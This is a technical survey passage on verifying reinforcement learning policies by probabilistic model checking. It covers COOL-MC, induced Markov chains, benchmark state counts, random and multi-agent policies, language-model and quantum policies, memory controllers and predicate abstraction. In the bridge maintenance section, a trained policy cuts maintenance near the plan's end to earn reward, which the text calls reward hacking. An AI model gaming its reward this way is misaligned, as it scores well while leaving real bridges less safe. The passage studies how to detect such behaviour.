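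Each COOL-MC query covers only one state, so the tool has to query every reachable state, and there must be few enough of them to list. Analyzing the network's calculations can instead establish a property for a whole range of inputs at once, even a continuous range.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used language models as the policy. An encoder I turns the state s into a written prompt, the language model f returns text, and a parser O extracts an action from that text:

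π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

If the text contains no valid action, the parser uses a preset action or raises an error. Storm then builds and checks the chain as before. The result applies to the prompt, model and parser together, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy that needs its own check. The language models generally performed worse than networks trained by reinforcement learning.

This construction works only if the policy always gives the same answer in the same state. Language models normally sample each word from a probability distribution, so the researchers fixed the random seed. Otherwise the chain would record one sampled answer per state, and the deployed model might answer differently. Gross and Spieker's *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* extends the method to policies that choose at random by design.

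### How much a policy removes in seven benchmarks

Gross and colleagues report the size of each model before and after fixing a trained policy, so their benchmarks show how much this shrinks the model. In Taxi, the agent must complete two jobs without running out of fuel, and a new passenger appears at a random location after each job. In Stock Market, it trades shares and must avoid bankruptcy. In Smart Grid, it balances electricity production against consumption. Crazy Climber and James Bond are simplified Atari games whose states are small images. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses slippery ice, and in Collision Avoidance, it must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. The percentages and the last column below are calculated from the paper's counts.

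| Benchmark | States in full model | States under policy | Transitions in full model | Transitions under policy | Outcomes per state under policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock Market | 14,760 | 130 (0.9%) | 89,506 | 377 (0.4%) | 2.9 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 (2.9%) | 39,608 | 507 (1.3%) | 2.0 |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 (14%) | 499,712 | 32,772 (7%) | 4.0 |
| Smart Grid | 271 | 40 (15%) | 10,144 | 176 (2%) | 4.4 |
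| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 (82%) | 152 | 34 (22%) | 2.4 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 (93%) | 3,182,592 | 1,105,920 (35%) | 6.9 |
| Collision 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 (93%) | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 (25%) | 29.3 |
| Collision 11×11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 (94%) | 211,956,692 | 52,433,826 (25%) | 29.6 |
| Collision 12×12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 (95%) | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 (25%) | 29.9 |

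If every state offers k actions with the same number of transitions each, keeping one action per state leaves 1/k of the transitions, or fewer if some states become unreachable. Collision Avoidance has four actions and keeps a quarter of its transitions, and James Bond has three and keeps about a third, so in both models nearly all of the reduction comes from removing the actions the policy doesn't choose. Taxi has six actions but keeps only 1.3% of its transitions, because most of its states become unreachable.

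This difference comes mainly from how much of the movement is random. In Collision Avoidance, the obstacles move whatever the agent does. An agent and two obstacles can be placed on a grid of 100 cells in 100³ = 1,000,000 ways, which is exactly the number of states left under the policy, so the policy seems to rule out no arrangement. The 29 outcomes per state are also consistent with largely random movement. If each obstacle moves in one of four random directions and the agent either moves or slips, each state has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 outcomes, or slightly fewer at the edges of the grid.

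In Taxi, position and fuel change mainly through the taxi's own actions. A taxi that always takes the same route between two places reaches each cell on the way with a predictable amount of fuel, so most combinations of position and fuel level never occur.

Frozen Lake fits the pattern less well. It has only 2.4 outcomes per state, yet 82% of its states remain. The ice moves the agent itself, and on such a small grid a few slips can carry it almost anywhere. The share of states that remain therefore depends on what the random events change as well as how many there are.

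A small chain does not mean the policy is good. *MC PIA* includes a policy for the 10×10 grid that was trained for only two episodes. Its chain has 100,000 states, a tenth as many as the chain of the trained policy in the table, but the agent collides after an average of 291 steps instead of 471. The state count equals 10 × 100 × 100, as one would expect if the agent never left a single row or column. An agent that learns to move around the whole grid can reach more states.

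### Memory and time

On a laptop with 8 GB, Storm ran out of memory with the full 10×10 model. With the policy fixed, Storm could check the 10×10 and 11×11 grids. On the 12×12 grid, COOL-MC finished building the chain after 6,619 seconds, but the model check then failed.

Keeping a quarter of the transitions allows the grid's side to be only 4^(1/6) ≈ 1.26 times as long, for example 11 cells instead of 9, because the number of arrangements grows with the sixth power of the side.

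Building the chain takes most of the time. For the 10×10 grid, COOL-MC took 3,106 seconds to build the chain, about 3 milliseconds per state, and Storm took 226 seconds to check it. The James Bond chain took 1,997 seconds to build and 0.28 seconds to check. The developers attribute the long build times to constructing the chain one state at a time. They report that COOL-MC uses less memory than running Storm or PRISM on the full model but takes longer to build the model.

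This trade is worthwhile only when the full model does not fit in memory. Taxi and Stock Market show the largest reductions, but both models are smaller than the full Orchard game, which Storm solved. Checking such models directly can also cover every policy. Gross and colleagues report that Storm ran out of memory on the full model only for Collision Avoidance, where the policy removed the smallest share of states.

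### Where the agent falls through the ice

In Frozen Lake, the agent starts in cell 0 of a 4×4 grid and has to reach a frisbee in cell 15. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 1/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/3. Gross and colleagues trained a network for 100,000 episodes in the Gym version and checked it on a PRISM model of the same lake. The probability of ever falling into the water was 0.18.

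Repeating the calculation from each cell showed where this risk comes from. The agent always reaches cell 9. There it chooses "down", but it may slip to cell 10, where its probability of reaching the frisbee is 0.76. From cell 10 it can slip again to cell 6, where the network chooses "left". Directly left of cell 6 is hole 5, the only hole the agent ever falls into. The chain leaves out three of the model's 17 states, presumably the other three holes.

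Whether choosing "left" next to a hole is a defect in the network depends on what other policies could achieve. The model is small enough to solve the maximisation equations for all policies by hand. The table gives each cell's number and the highest probability of reaching the frisbee from that cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 (start): 14/17 | 1: 14/17 | 2: 14/17 | 3: 14/17 |
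| Row 2 | 4: 14/17 | 5: hole | 6: 9/17 | 7: hole |
| Row 3 | 8: 14/17 | 9: 14/17 | 10: 13/17 | 11: hole |
| Row 4 | 12: hole | 13: 15/17 | 14: 16/17 | 15: frisbee |

Cell 6 has a hole on either side. If the agent chooses "up" or "down" there, it slips into one of them with probability 2/3. If it chooses "left", it falls into hole 5 with probability 1/3 and otherwise moves to cell 2 or 10, so the value of cell 6 is (0 + 14/17 + 13/17)/3 = 9/17. "Left" is therefore one of the two best choices.

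The network's results match these optimal values. Its 0.76 at cell 10 is 13/17, and its 0.18 risk of falling in is 3/17. It therefore reaches the frisbee with probability 14/17, the highest any policy can achieve. An agent can avoid the water by staying in the top row and always choosing "up", but then it never gets the frisbee. If a risk of 0.18 is unacceptable, the designer would have to accept fewer successful crossings or change the task, because more training for the same reward will not help.

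Training scores understated how well this network performed. Its best average reward over 100 training episodes was 0.56, meaning it reached the frisbee in 56 of them, while the check gave a probability of 0.82. One reason is that the agent explored during training by choosing at least a tenth of its actions at random. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues also found large differences between training scores and separate test runs on several benchmarks.

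### A smaller tank and a worse fuel gauge

Gross and colleagues trained two taxi networks with a ten-unit fuel tank, then asked how the networks would perform in other cars. For a car with a smaller tank, they lowered the capacity in the PRISM model and checked the same network again.

For a car with a less precise gauge, they leave the model alone and change the network's input, which they call feature remapping. Write a state as (q, i), where i is the fuel level and q is everything else. A function μ converts the true fuel level into the gauge reading, and the new policy is

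τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i)).

In one example, the gauge reads 6 for every level from 6 to 10. A taxi with nine units of fuel has nine in the model, but the network receives a 6. The taxi might therefore head for the filling station when it has plenty of fuel, and the computed probabilities reflect this. The policy still chooses one action per state, so the result is a Markov chain with a single probability for each property. Gross and colleagues computed the probabilities of finishing two jobs and of running out of fuel for different tanks, gauges and combinations of the two.

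Remapping requires knowing what the gauge will read. If the designer knows only that the true level lies somewhere in a group K, such as 8 to 10, the tool can allow every action that the network would choose at any level in that group:

τ(q, i) = { π(q, k) : k in K }, where K is the group that contains i.

Suppose that in some position the network drives north with 8 or 9 units and west with 10. The new policy then allows both directions at all three levels. This policy is permissive, like the one that ties and gaps produced in MoCReL, but here the analyst adds the extra options deliberately. Because choices remain, Storm computes the lowest and highest probability over them.

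The original network's probability must lie between these bounds, because the action it chooses at the true level is always among those allowed. The bounds also cover a gauge whose error changes from moment to moment, as long as its reading stays within the right group. They can be loose, since the upper bound may reflect the most harmful misreading in every state, which no real gauge would produce. Gross and colleagues varied the range of fuel levels and found that smaller groups bring the bounds closer.

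In the vehicle example, suppose the network chooses "short" with a half-full tank, "long" with a full one, and "fast" at midway in either case. Without a reliable gauge, the permissive policy allows both "short" and "long" at start. Going "short" crashes with probability 0.05, the lower bound, and going "long" and then "fast" crashes with probability 0.10, the upper bound. The restricted model has all four states again, because midway is now reachable.

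Every policy that keeps to these actions meets a limit of 0.10, and none meets a limit of 0.04. A limit of 0.06 is undecided because the vehicle meets it by going "short" but not by going "long". The bounds don't rule out a safer policy outside this set, such as going "long" and then "careful".

### The formal model and its missing link to the simulator

COOL-MC needs a formal model, though it doesn't need a Gym environment. According to Gros and colleagues, this excludes most of the benchmarks that AI researchers use, because those are simulators that produce a next state without providing the probabilities behind it. To use COOL-MC on one of these benchmarks, someone would first have to write a PRISM model that behaves the same way.

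When a network is trained in a separate simulator, COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between that simulator and the PRISM model. The network must be able to read the model's states, with features remapped if necessary, but the tool does not establish that an action has the same effects in both. In Frozen Lake, the figure of 0.18 is correct for the PRISM model whatever happened in training, because the simulator only affected which network training produced. Applying the figure to the Gym version requires a separate argument that both lakes have holes in the same places and equally slippery ice. Training on the PRISM model itself removes the need for this argument, though the model may still differ from the real system.

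Gross and colleagues trained the Collision Avoidance network on a 5×5 grid without slipping, then checked it on grids of 10×10 and larger, where the agent fails to move with probability 0.1. Three quarters of the cells on the 10×10 grid lie outside the area where the network trained. A table would have had no entries for those cells, but the network returned an action in every one. In the documentation, a policy trained and checked on the small grid had probability 0 of colliding within 200 steps. On the 10×10 grid, the network collides after 471 steps on average. The 471-step average is valid even though the network never trained on that grid, because the check depends only on the actions the network returns.

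MoGym, another tool from 2022, also trains agents on formal models and then checks them, but it uses a different modelling language, JANI, and estimates probabilities from simulated runs. Simulation needs little memory, but the results have a margin of error. In a benchmark where a car drives through a city, MoGym estimated that the car reaches its destination with probability 86.57% under a trained policy. An exhaustive check found a probability of 86.45% under the best possible policy. The estimate can exceed the optimum because its margin of error was one percentage point at 95% confidence.

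MoGym also differs in how it handles choices in a model that do not belong to the agent, such as the order in which other components act. It picks among them at random with equal probability and warns the user. Its estimate is therefore an average over those choices, and the policy could perform much worse under a harmful order. Gross and colleagues name permissive policies and feature remapping as the main features that MoGym lacks.

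## The same construction for random policies, several agents and bridge maintenance

The networks in COOL-MC's 2022 benchmarks return one action per state. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), train a policy that gives each action a probability and draws one according to those probabilities. COOL-MC at first handled such a policy by always taking its most likely action. In 2024 Gross and Spieker replaced this with a construction that keeps every action the policy might take.

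### Weighting each action by its probability

Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The tool first builds an MDP containing every action for which π(a | s) is above zero. It then weights these actions to get the induced Markov chain:

P(s, s') = Σ over actions a of [ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s') ].

If the policy always takes the same action in a state, that action has weight 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The tool still queries the policy once per state, but each query now returns a probability for every action.

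Suppose the vehicle from the four-state example goes "short" with probability 0.8 and "long" with probability 0.2, and always drives "fast" at midway. From start, the chain leads to goal with probability 0.76, to crash with probability 0.04 and to midway with probability 0.2. The total crash probability is therefore 0.04 + 0.2 · 0.10 = 0.06, and the chain contains all four states. Checking only the most likely action never reaches midway and gives a crash probability of 0.05.

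The shortcut can also overstate the risk. If the vehicle went "long" with probability 0.6 and "short" with probability 0.4, it would crash with probability 0.6 · 0.10 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.08, but the shortcut would give 0.10. Its result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. The result is exact if the deployed vehicle also always takes the most likely action.

Treating this as a permissive policy would give the earlier range of 0.05 to 0.10, which holds however often the vehicle picks each action.

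### How little a random policy removes

Networks usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a positive probability, however small. Such a policy can therefore reach every state that the full model can.

Gross and Spieker's results fit this. They trained PPO networks for three games and compared their method with two baselines, the shortcut of using only the most likely action and a check of the full model. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The other two games, Crazy Climber and Avoidance, resemble the 2022 benchmarks. Each cell below gives the values for the most likely action, the random policy and the full model, in that order.

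| Event | States | Transitions | Probability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the chicken crosses | 123 / 496 / 496 | 340 / 2,000 / 2,800 | 0.7 / 0.7 / 1.0 | 2.5 / 11 / 0.06 |
| Freeway: it turns back | 21 / 272 / 272 | 36 / 1,120 / 1,552 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 6 / 0.07 |
| Crazy Climber: an object hits the climber | 8,192 / 40,960 / 40,960 | 32,768 / 270,336 / 385,024 | 0.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 146 / 1,313 / 0.4 |
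| Avoidance: a collision within 100 steps | 625 / 15,625 / 15,625 | 8,698 / 892,165 / 1,529,185 | 0.84 / 0.84 / 1.0 | 1.5 / 1,325 / 2.0 |

In every row, the random policy reaches as many states as the full model contains, but the number of transitions falls by 28% to 42%. When two actions can lead to the same state, the weighted sum merges their transitions into one, so a lower count doesn't mean that the policy removed any behaviour. In Gross and Spieker's worked example, "up" leads to cell C with probability 0.8 and "down" leads there with probability 0.4. A policy that picks "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7 has a single transition to C, with probability 0.3 · 0.8 + 0.7 · 0.4 = 0.52.

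Merging can account for a large drop in the number of transitions. In *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross (2025) built the Frozen Lake chain for policies that give every action a positive probability. The chain kept all 17 states but had 48 transitions instead of 152.

Gross and Spieker argue that the full model would run out of memory before their chain does. Their measurements support this only for the number of transitions. The full model was also much faster to check. It took at most 2 seconds, while the chain took up to 22 minutes because building it requires querying the network in every state. In these benchmarks, the method's advantage is that it describes the trained policy. For Freeway, a result of 1.0 for the full model means that some policy always gets the chicken across, while the trained policy succeeds with probability 0.7.

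### A game in which the shortcut reports the opposite

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives a collision probability of 0.0 and the weighted chain gives 1.0. Falling objects never hit a climber that always takes the most likely action. The random policy occasionally makes a different move, and because the property sets no time limit, an object eventually hits the climber.

In a finite Markov chain, an event that stays possible from every reachable state eventually happens with probability 1. The result of 1.0 therefore doesn't depend on how rarely the policy makes a dangerous move. If the climber had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision at each step, it would last 1,000 steps on average, and at one in a million it would last a million, but the check would return 1.0 in both cases.

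The Avoidance result is more informative because the property counts only collisions within 100 steps. The shortcut and the weighted chain agree to two decimal places on this property.

### Agents that take turns

A check can also cover several trained agents at once. *Turn-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2023) adds a variable to the MDP that records whose turn it is. A small program called the wrapper reads this variable and passes the state to the network of the agent that moves next. Storm receives one action per state, as it would from a single policy.

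One benchmark imitates a Pokémon battle, in which two agents choose between attacks and healing potions. For the end of a battle, with 20 hit points and one potion left, the full model ran out of memory at 31,502,736 states. With both trained policies fixed, only 6,720 states are reachable, about 0.02% of that number. For a whole battle, starting from 100 hit points, the check did not finish within 24 hours even with both policies fixed.

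In another benchmark, each agent repeatedly chooses between two gambles. The largest full model that fitted in memory had 23 agents and 100,663,296 states, while the check of trained policies handled over 100 agents. With 25 agents, the trained policies produce a chain of 50 states and 51 transitions, so almost every state has a single successor. So little randomness makes this an unusually favourable case. But the time per state grows steeply with the number of agents. At 100 agents, a chain of 100 states took 296 seconds, or about 3 seconds per state.

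The wrapper fixes every agent's choices, which is appropriate when one team deploys them all. In a battle with 5 hit points and no potions, agent 1 wins with probability 0.34, but this holds only against the network that Gross trained as its opponent. When someone deploys agent 1 against unknown players, a sound check would fix only agent 1's actions and leave the opponent's choices open, as MCRL does with the durations in its timed games. The check would have to explore a larger model, and it would return the lowest probability of winning over all opponents, which cannot exceed 0.34.

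The 2023 method also replaces a random policy with its likeliest actions, so its results can contain the error that the 2024 construction removes.

### Three bridges and one budget

In the most detailed application so far, an authority has to maintain three bridges over 20 years. Gross's 2026 bridge study models this as an MDP with seven variables. Three hold the bridges' conditions on the US inspection scale, from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). The other four hold the money left, the year within a four-year budget cycle, the year of the plan, and a flag for whether the bridges have received their initial ratings. Each bridge starts at 7, 8 or 9 with equal probability.

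Every year the policy chooses one action for each bridge. Doing nothing is free, minor maintenance costs 1 unit, major maintenance costs 2 and replacement costs 4. With four actions and three bridges, there are 4³ = 64 combinations. The budget of 10 units is never enough to replace all three bridges at once, and it rules out more combinations as the money is spent. The budget refills every four years, and unspent money does not carry over. Without maintenance, a bridge's condition drops by at most one level a year, and a drop becomes more likely as the condition worsens.

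For each year that ends without a failure, the agent receives a reward of

1 − (cost of the year's maintenance) / 12.

A year without maintenance therefore earns 1, and a year that costs 6 units earns 0.5. A run ends when any bridge fails or after 20 years. Gross trained a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons for 10,000 runs, using PPO with a discount factor of 0.99. PPO trains a random policy, but Gross defines the checked policy as returning a fixed action in each state, so the results would not apply to a controller that draws its actions at random.

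| Event within the 20 years | Probability | States in the chain | Transitions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 | 227,468 | 51.1 |
| A bridge becomes critical (2 or below) | 0.1191 | 13,766 | 100,444 | 20.1 |
| A bridge becomes poor | 0.3616 | 5,174 | 31,494 | 6.5 |
| The budget reaches zero | 0.00000117 | 27,033 | 216,187 | 56.6 |

The full model has 156,579 states and 50,915,203 transitions. The largest of these chains keeps 18% of the states but only 0.4% of the transitions, because the policy picks one of up to 63 actions in each state. The chains for "poor" and "critical" are smaller because those events end a path sooner.

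Storm could also check the full model, so fixing the policy wasn't necessary to get an answer. Gross expects the saving to matter for larger networks of bridges, which the study does not test. The full check found that the lowest possible probability of a bridge failure is 0. Some policy with the same budget therefore never lets a bridge fail, and the trained policy's 3.55% failure probability comes from its own decisions. A minimum of 0 is plausible because a bridge that starts at 7 takes at least seven years to fail even without maintenance, which leaves time to repair it.

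Gross reads the tiny probability of an empty budget as a sign of cautious spending, but it could also result from how the simulator handles actions the network can't afford. The network's most frequent choice, made in 33.6% of the chain's states, is minor maintenance on two bridges and major maintenance on the third, which costs 4 units in total. Choosing it twice leaves 2 units, too few for a third time in the same cycle. When the network picks an action it can't afford, the simulator substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. Under the study's naming scheme, that action is to do nothing, so the 2 units stay in the budget. If this happens often, the budget rarely reaches zero even though the network keeps choosing actions that exceed it.

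### Why the bridge policy lets bridges fail

The probabilities alone do not explain the policy's decisions, so Gross changes what the network observes and checks the network again, using the same feature remapping that simulated a faulty fuel gauge in the taxi.

One test sets the network's year input so that it always indicates the last four years of the plan. This raises the probability of a failure from 0.0355 to 0.0754. The network evidently maintains the bridges less when the plan is about to end. In the model, a failure after year 20 carries no penalty, while every unit saved before then earns reward.

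Gross calls this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. More training for the same reward is unlikely to remove the behaviour, because cutting maintenance near the end helps the policy earn it. The designer could instead extend the plan or reward the policy for leaving the bridges in good condition.

Another test replaces the exact rating of bridge 1 with one of three coarse grades. The probability of a failure barely changes, from 0.03547 to 0.03542, so this policy does not need a precise rating for that bridge. Gross suggests shrinking the model by using a coarser scale there too. The test doesn't show that this would be safe, because it changed only the network's input for one bridge and kept all ten ratings in the model.

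Gross also measures how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each input, averaged over the states of the chain. The rating of bridge 1 has a mean effect of 2.09, compared with 1.28 for bridge 2 and 0.88 for bridge 3. Even in states where only bridge 2 is in poor condition, the rating of bridge 1 has a larger effect than that of bridge 2. When only bridge 3 is in poor condition, its rating ranks sixth among the seven inputs.

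This suggests that the network neglects bridge 3, but the averages give very rare states the same weight as common ones, so they do not show how much of the failure risk comes from this neglect. Repeating the model check with some of the policy's actions changed can measure such effects. When Gross substituted major maintenance for every full bridge replacement, the failure probability stayed at 3.55%, so the policy's replacements do not make the bridges safer than major maintenance would.

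Most of the deterioration rates in the model are invented. Only those for ratings 4 to 7 come from earlier research, on the cables of a bridge. The model also gives the network each bridge's true condition, whereas real inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points. The 3.55% is therefore not an estimate for any real bridge. Gross argues that faults such as cutting maintenance near the end are properties of the policy and may carry over to similar environments, which would make even a small artificial model useful for finding them.

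### Language models and quantum circuits

In their 2025 work on language models as policies, Gross and colleagues reused Frozen Lake, Taxi and Stock Market, three small benchmarks from 2022. The largest had 14,760 states at the time. They tested locally run open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek families. The Taxi prompt gives only the position and the fuel level, so states that differ only in the passenger's location produce the same prompt and the same action. The construction still works because the action depends only on the current state.

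Random answers are a greater problem. Ollama, the software that runs the models, did not provide next-word probabilities, so the tool could not calculate the weighted sum and used fixed random seeds instead. Suppose a language model drove the vehicle, answering "short" with probability 0.8 and "long" with probability 0.2, and always answering "fast" at midway. The check would return 0.05 for about four seeds in five and 0.10 for the rest. No seed would give 0.06, the crash probability of a model that draws a new answer each time.

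Access to the word probabilities would help most with short answers. An action's probability is the total probability of all the texts that the parser maps to that action. If the model answers in one word, this sum has few terms, but if it writes out its reasoning first, an enormous number of texts can lead to the same action.

Policies that run on quantum circuits are random because measuring the circuit gives a random outcome. Gross simulates the circuit on an ordinary computer and calculates the action probabilities exactly, so one query per state is enough and the weighted sum applies. The chains have between 7 and 496 states, and the largest took 84 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for an ordinary network on the same task.

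Hardware noise changes the action probabilities in the chain, so Gross can check the same circuit at different noise levels. Noise usually made the policies worse. But in a toy navigation task called Ski, where the noiseless circuit did slightly worse than the ordinary network, a low level of one kind of noise raised the circuit's probability of reaching the goal to 27% above the network's. The method can't represent noise that changes over time, because the action would then depend on more than the current state. It also requires a circuit small enough to simulate, which limits it to policies that an ordinary computer could also run.

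### Policies that need memory

An agent that sees only part of the state may need to remember what it saw earlier. It can then take different actions on two visits to the same state, so a single query per state no longer describes the policy. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a 4×3 grid that sees only the colour of its cell. The cells along its path look alike, so it has to count three moves to the right before it goes up. Each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot where it was. All three moves to the right succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and from there the robot can stay safe forever. If it always went right on seeing that colour, it would eventually leave the grid.

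The construction still works if the memory is finite. A finite-state controller has a set of nodes, each of which stands for something the agent remembers, such as "two moves made". Let O(s) be what the agent observes in state s. In node n, the controller takes the action γ(n, O(s)) and moves to the node δ(n, O(s)). The model checker then explores pairs of a state and a node:

P((s, n), (s', n')) = T(s, γ(n, O(s)), s') if n' = δ(n, O(s)), and 0 otherwise.

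The tool now makes one query per pair, and the chain can have as many states as the number of model states times the number of controller nodes.

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, CPLUS, builds such controllers and checks them with Storm. It gets its actions from DESPOT, a planner that uses simulation to estimate the best action after a given history, rather than from a trained network. A learning algorithm then generalises these actions into a controller. If the controller is not safe enough, Storm returns a set of unsafe paths, and CPLUS searches them for a point where the controller and DESPOT choose different actions. It uses this point to refine the controller, or gives up if it finds none. MoCReL, by contrast, did not use its counterexamples in the next round of training.

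For these partially observed models, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy meets a given safety threshold. But a model checker can verify one policy, given as a finite controller, against that threshold in time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the controller.

In a hallway with 154 states, where the robot has to go right 50 times and then down, CPLUS found a controller with 53 nodes in 139 seconds, so the chain can have up to 154 × 53 = 8,162 states. In a card game with 197 states, the controller needed 356 nodes, so the chain can have up to 70,132 states. On the next larger version of the game, which has 356 states, CPLUS found no controller within its 10-minute limit.

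PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers of increasing size, failed on the long hallway and on both card games. It did much better on random grids, where a single-node controller is often enough. On five 20×20 grids with a required safety probability above 0.5, PAYNT found a controller for four in about a hundredth of a second each, while CPLUS found none.

Neural networks with memory are harder to fit into this scheme. A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of real numbers that may never repeat exactly, so the number of pairs can grow without limit. Other researchers have extracted finite controllers from such networks, but according to Chakraborty and colleagues, the extraction comes without formal guarantees. A model checker can verify the extracted controller, but the result applies only to that controller, not to the original network.

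## When the reachable states cannot be listed: grouping them or sampling them

COOL-MC queries the network once in every reachable state, so it must be able to list those states. It cannot do this for a pendulum that a network must keep upright if the pendulum can start anywhere in a range of angles. The pendulum's state consists of two real numbers, the angle and the angular velocity, so even a narrow range of angles contains infinitely many starting positions, and each begins its own chain of states. From one exact starting position, the list can still be short. If each step has two possible outcomes, seven steps produce at most 255 states.

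Whole-number variables can also make the list too long. In the 8-puzzle, eight tiles slide around a 3×3 frame, which gives 9! = 362,880 arrangements. One test version gives each tile a counter that goes up whenever a move of that tile fails. If each counter had only ten values, the eight counters would multiply the number of states by 100 million.

A verifier can instead analyze groups of states together, or simulate a limited number of runs and estimate the probability from them.

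### Groups defined by predicates

Predicate abstraction, a technique from 1997, groups states by the conditions they satisfy. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduces policy predicate abstraction, which applies the technique to the behaviour that a neural network policy allows.

Their models have whole-number variables with fixed ranges. An action can have several possible outcomes, but the models don't include probabilities for them. The user supplies a start condition, an unsafe condition and a set of predicates, which are linear conditions such as x ≥ y. Two states belong to the same group if each predicate is either true in both or false in both. Ten predicates produce at most 1,024 groups, however many states there are.

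The program draws an arrow from group A to group B if the network's action in at least one state in A can lead to a state in B. It starts from the groups that contain start states and follows the arrows. If it never reaches a group that contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

### One query to the solver

To decide whether an arrow exists, the program uses an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints or shows that there are none. Vinzent and colleagues illustrate this with two variables, x and y, that range from 0 to 5, and the single predicate x ≥ y. An action, here called "lower", is available when x ≥ y and reduces x by 1. Suppose that states with x < y are unsafe. Ignoring the policy, an arrow leads from the safe group to the unsafe one if some values satisfy all of these constraints:

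- x ≥ y, so the state is in the safe group and "lower" is available;
- x' = x − 1 and y' = y, where x' and y' are the values after the action;
- x' < y', so the new state is unsafe;
- all four values lie between 0 and 5.

The values x = y = 1 satisfy them, so the arrow exists.

With a policy, the query also includes the whole network. Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(z, 0). The solver treats this as two cases, one where z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, and one where z ≥ 0 and the output is z. A last constraint requires "lower" to have the highest score.

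Suppose the network gives "lower" the score max(x − y, 0) and always gives the only other action, "stay", the score 0.5. It picks "lower" only when x is greater than y, but "lower" leads to an unsafe state only when x equals y. No values satisfy both conditions, so the arrow disappears. "Stay" changes nothing, so the policy is safe from all 21 states with x ≥ y, and the solver shows this without checking them one by one.

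The query is hard to solve for real networks. Two layers of 64 neurons have 128 neurons with two cases each, and a general-purpose solver could rarely handle so many combinations. The researchers therefore first allow the variables to take fractional values so that they can use Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. If no fractional solution exists, there is no whole-number solution either. If Marabou returns x = y = 1.5, the program tries again with x ≤ 1 and with x ≥ 2, and keeps splitting until it finds whole numbers or no cases remain.

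### Why a proof holds but an alarm may be false

If the policy takes the system from state s to state s' in a real run, then s is a solution to the query for the groups containing s and s', so the program has drawn an arrow from the first group to the second. Every real run therefore follows the arrows, and if no path of arrows reaches an unsafe group, no run reaches an unsafe state.

The converse does not hold, because an arrow needs only one suitable state in its group, and real runs may never visit that state. For example, a different network might pick "lower" at x = y = 1 but "stay" at x = y = 3, with every run starting at x = y = 3. The state x = y = 1 produces an arrow to the unsafe group, so the program reports a violation, even though every run stays at x = y = 3.

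When the 2022 program raised such a false alarm, the user had to supply better predicates. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the search for them. When the 2023 program finds a path of arrows to an unsafe group, it proceeds as follows.

1. It asks the solver whether the model allows the reported sequence of actions to end in an unsafe state, whatever the network would choose. If not, it works backwards from the condition that failed and adds new predicates. From x = 5 and y = 2, for example, one "lower" cannot make x smaller than y, so it adds x − 1 < y, the condition under which it could.
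2. If the model allows the sequence, the program takes one run that follows it and queries the network in each state. If the network picks the reported action every time, the violation is real.
3. If the network picks something else in a state s, the program compares s with the state w that produced the arrow, and adds predicates that separate them. In the example, s is x = y = 3 and w is x = y = 1, so it adds x > 1 and y > 1.

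It then rebuilds the groups and searches again. Step 2 tries only one run, so the program may dismiss a sequence of actions that would be unsafe from another start. This delays the answer but does not make it wrong. Each round splits at least one group, and the number of states is finite, so the procedure must end with either a proof of safety or a real unsafe run. In the worst case, each group ends up with only one state, so the program has to list the states individually, which grouping was meant to avoid.

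In the 2022 version, a run stops if the network picks an unavailable action, so a network that gets stuck immediately counts as safe. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, extended the method to policies that choose only among the available actions, but a proof of safety still does not show that the policy ever reaches its goal.

### The abstraction with and without the policy

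Vinzent and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. The limits were 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In Racetrack, a car must not hit a wall. In Blocksworld, only a limited number of blocks may lie on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain tile positions are forbidden, and in Transport, a truck must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load. The researchers chose the predicates by hand, added more step by step, and built the abstraction both with and without the policy.

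With few predicates, including the policy made the work slower, because the groups were large and the solver had to analyse the network over a wide range of inputs for each query. With more predicates, including the policy made the work faster in Racetrack, Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, because the policy made many groups unreachable, which saved more time than the network queries took. In Transport, the version with the policy only matched the speed of the version without it. Vinzent and colleagues caution that the result depends on their networks being small.

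In Blocksworld, the best predicate set described the blocks' positions exactly and ignored the counters of failed moves. With this set, the program proved the policies safe from every start. For the 8-puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 start groups safe. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates separated every state, so grouping did not help.

The researchers also tried listing the states that the policy can reach, as COOL-MC does. This took less than a second per network in Racetrack but ran out of memory on every other task. Another method they tried, bounded model checking, uses the solver to search for an unsafe run of a given length and needs one copy of the network for each step. It found some unsafe runs of one to three steps, but outside Racetrack it never got past seven steps.

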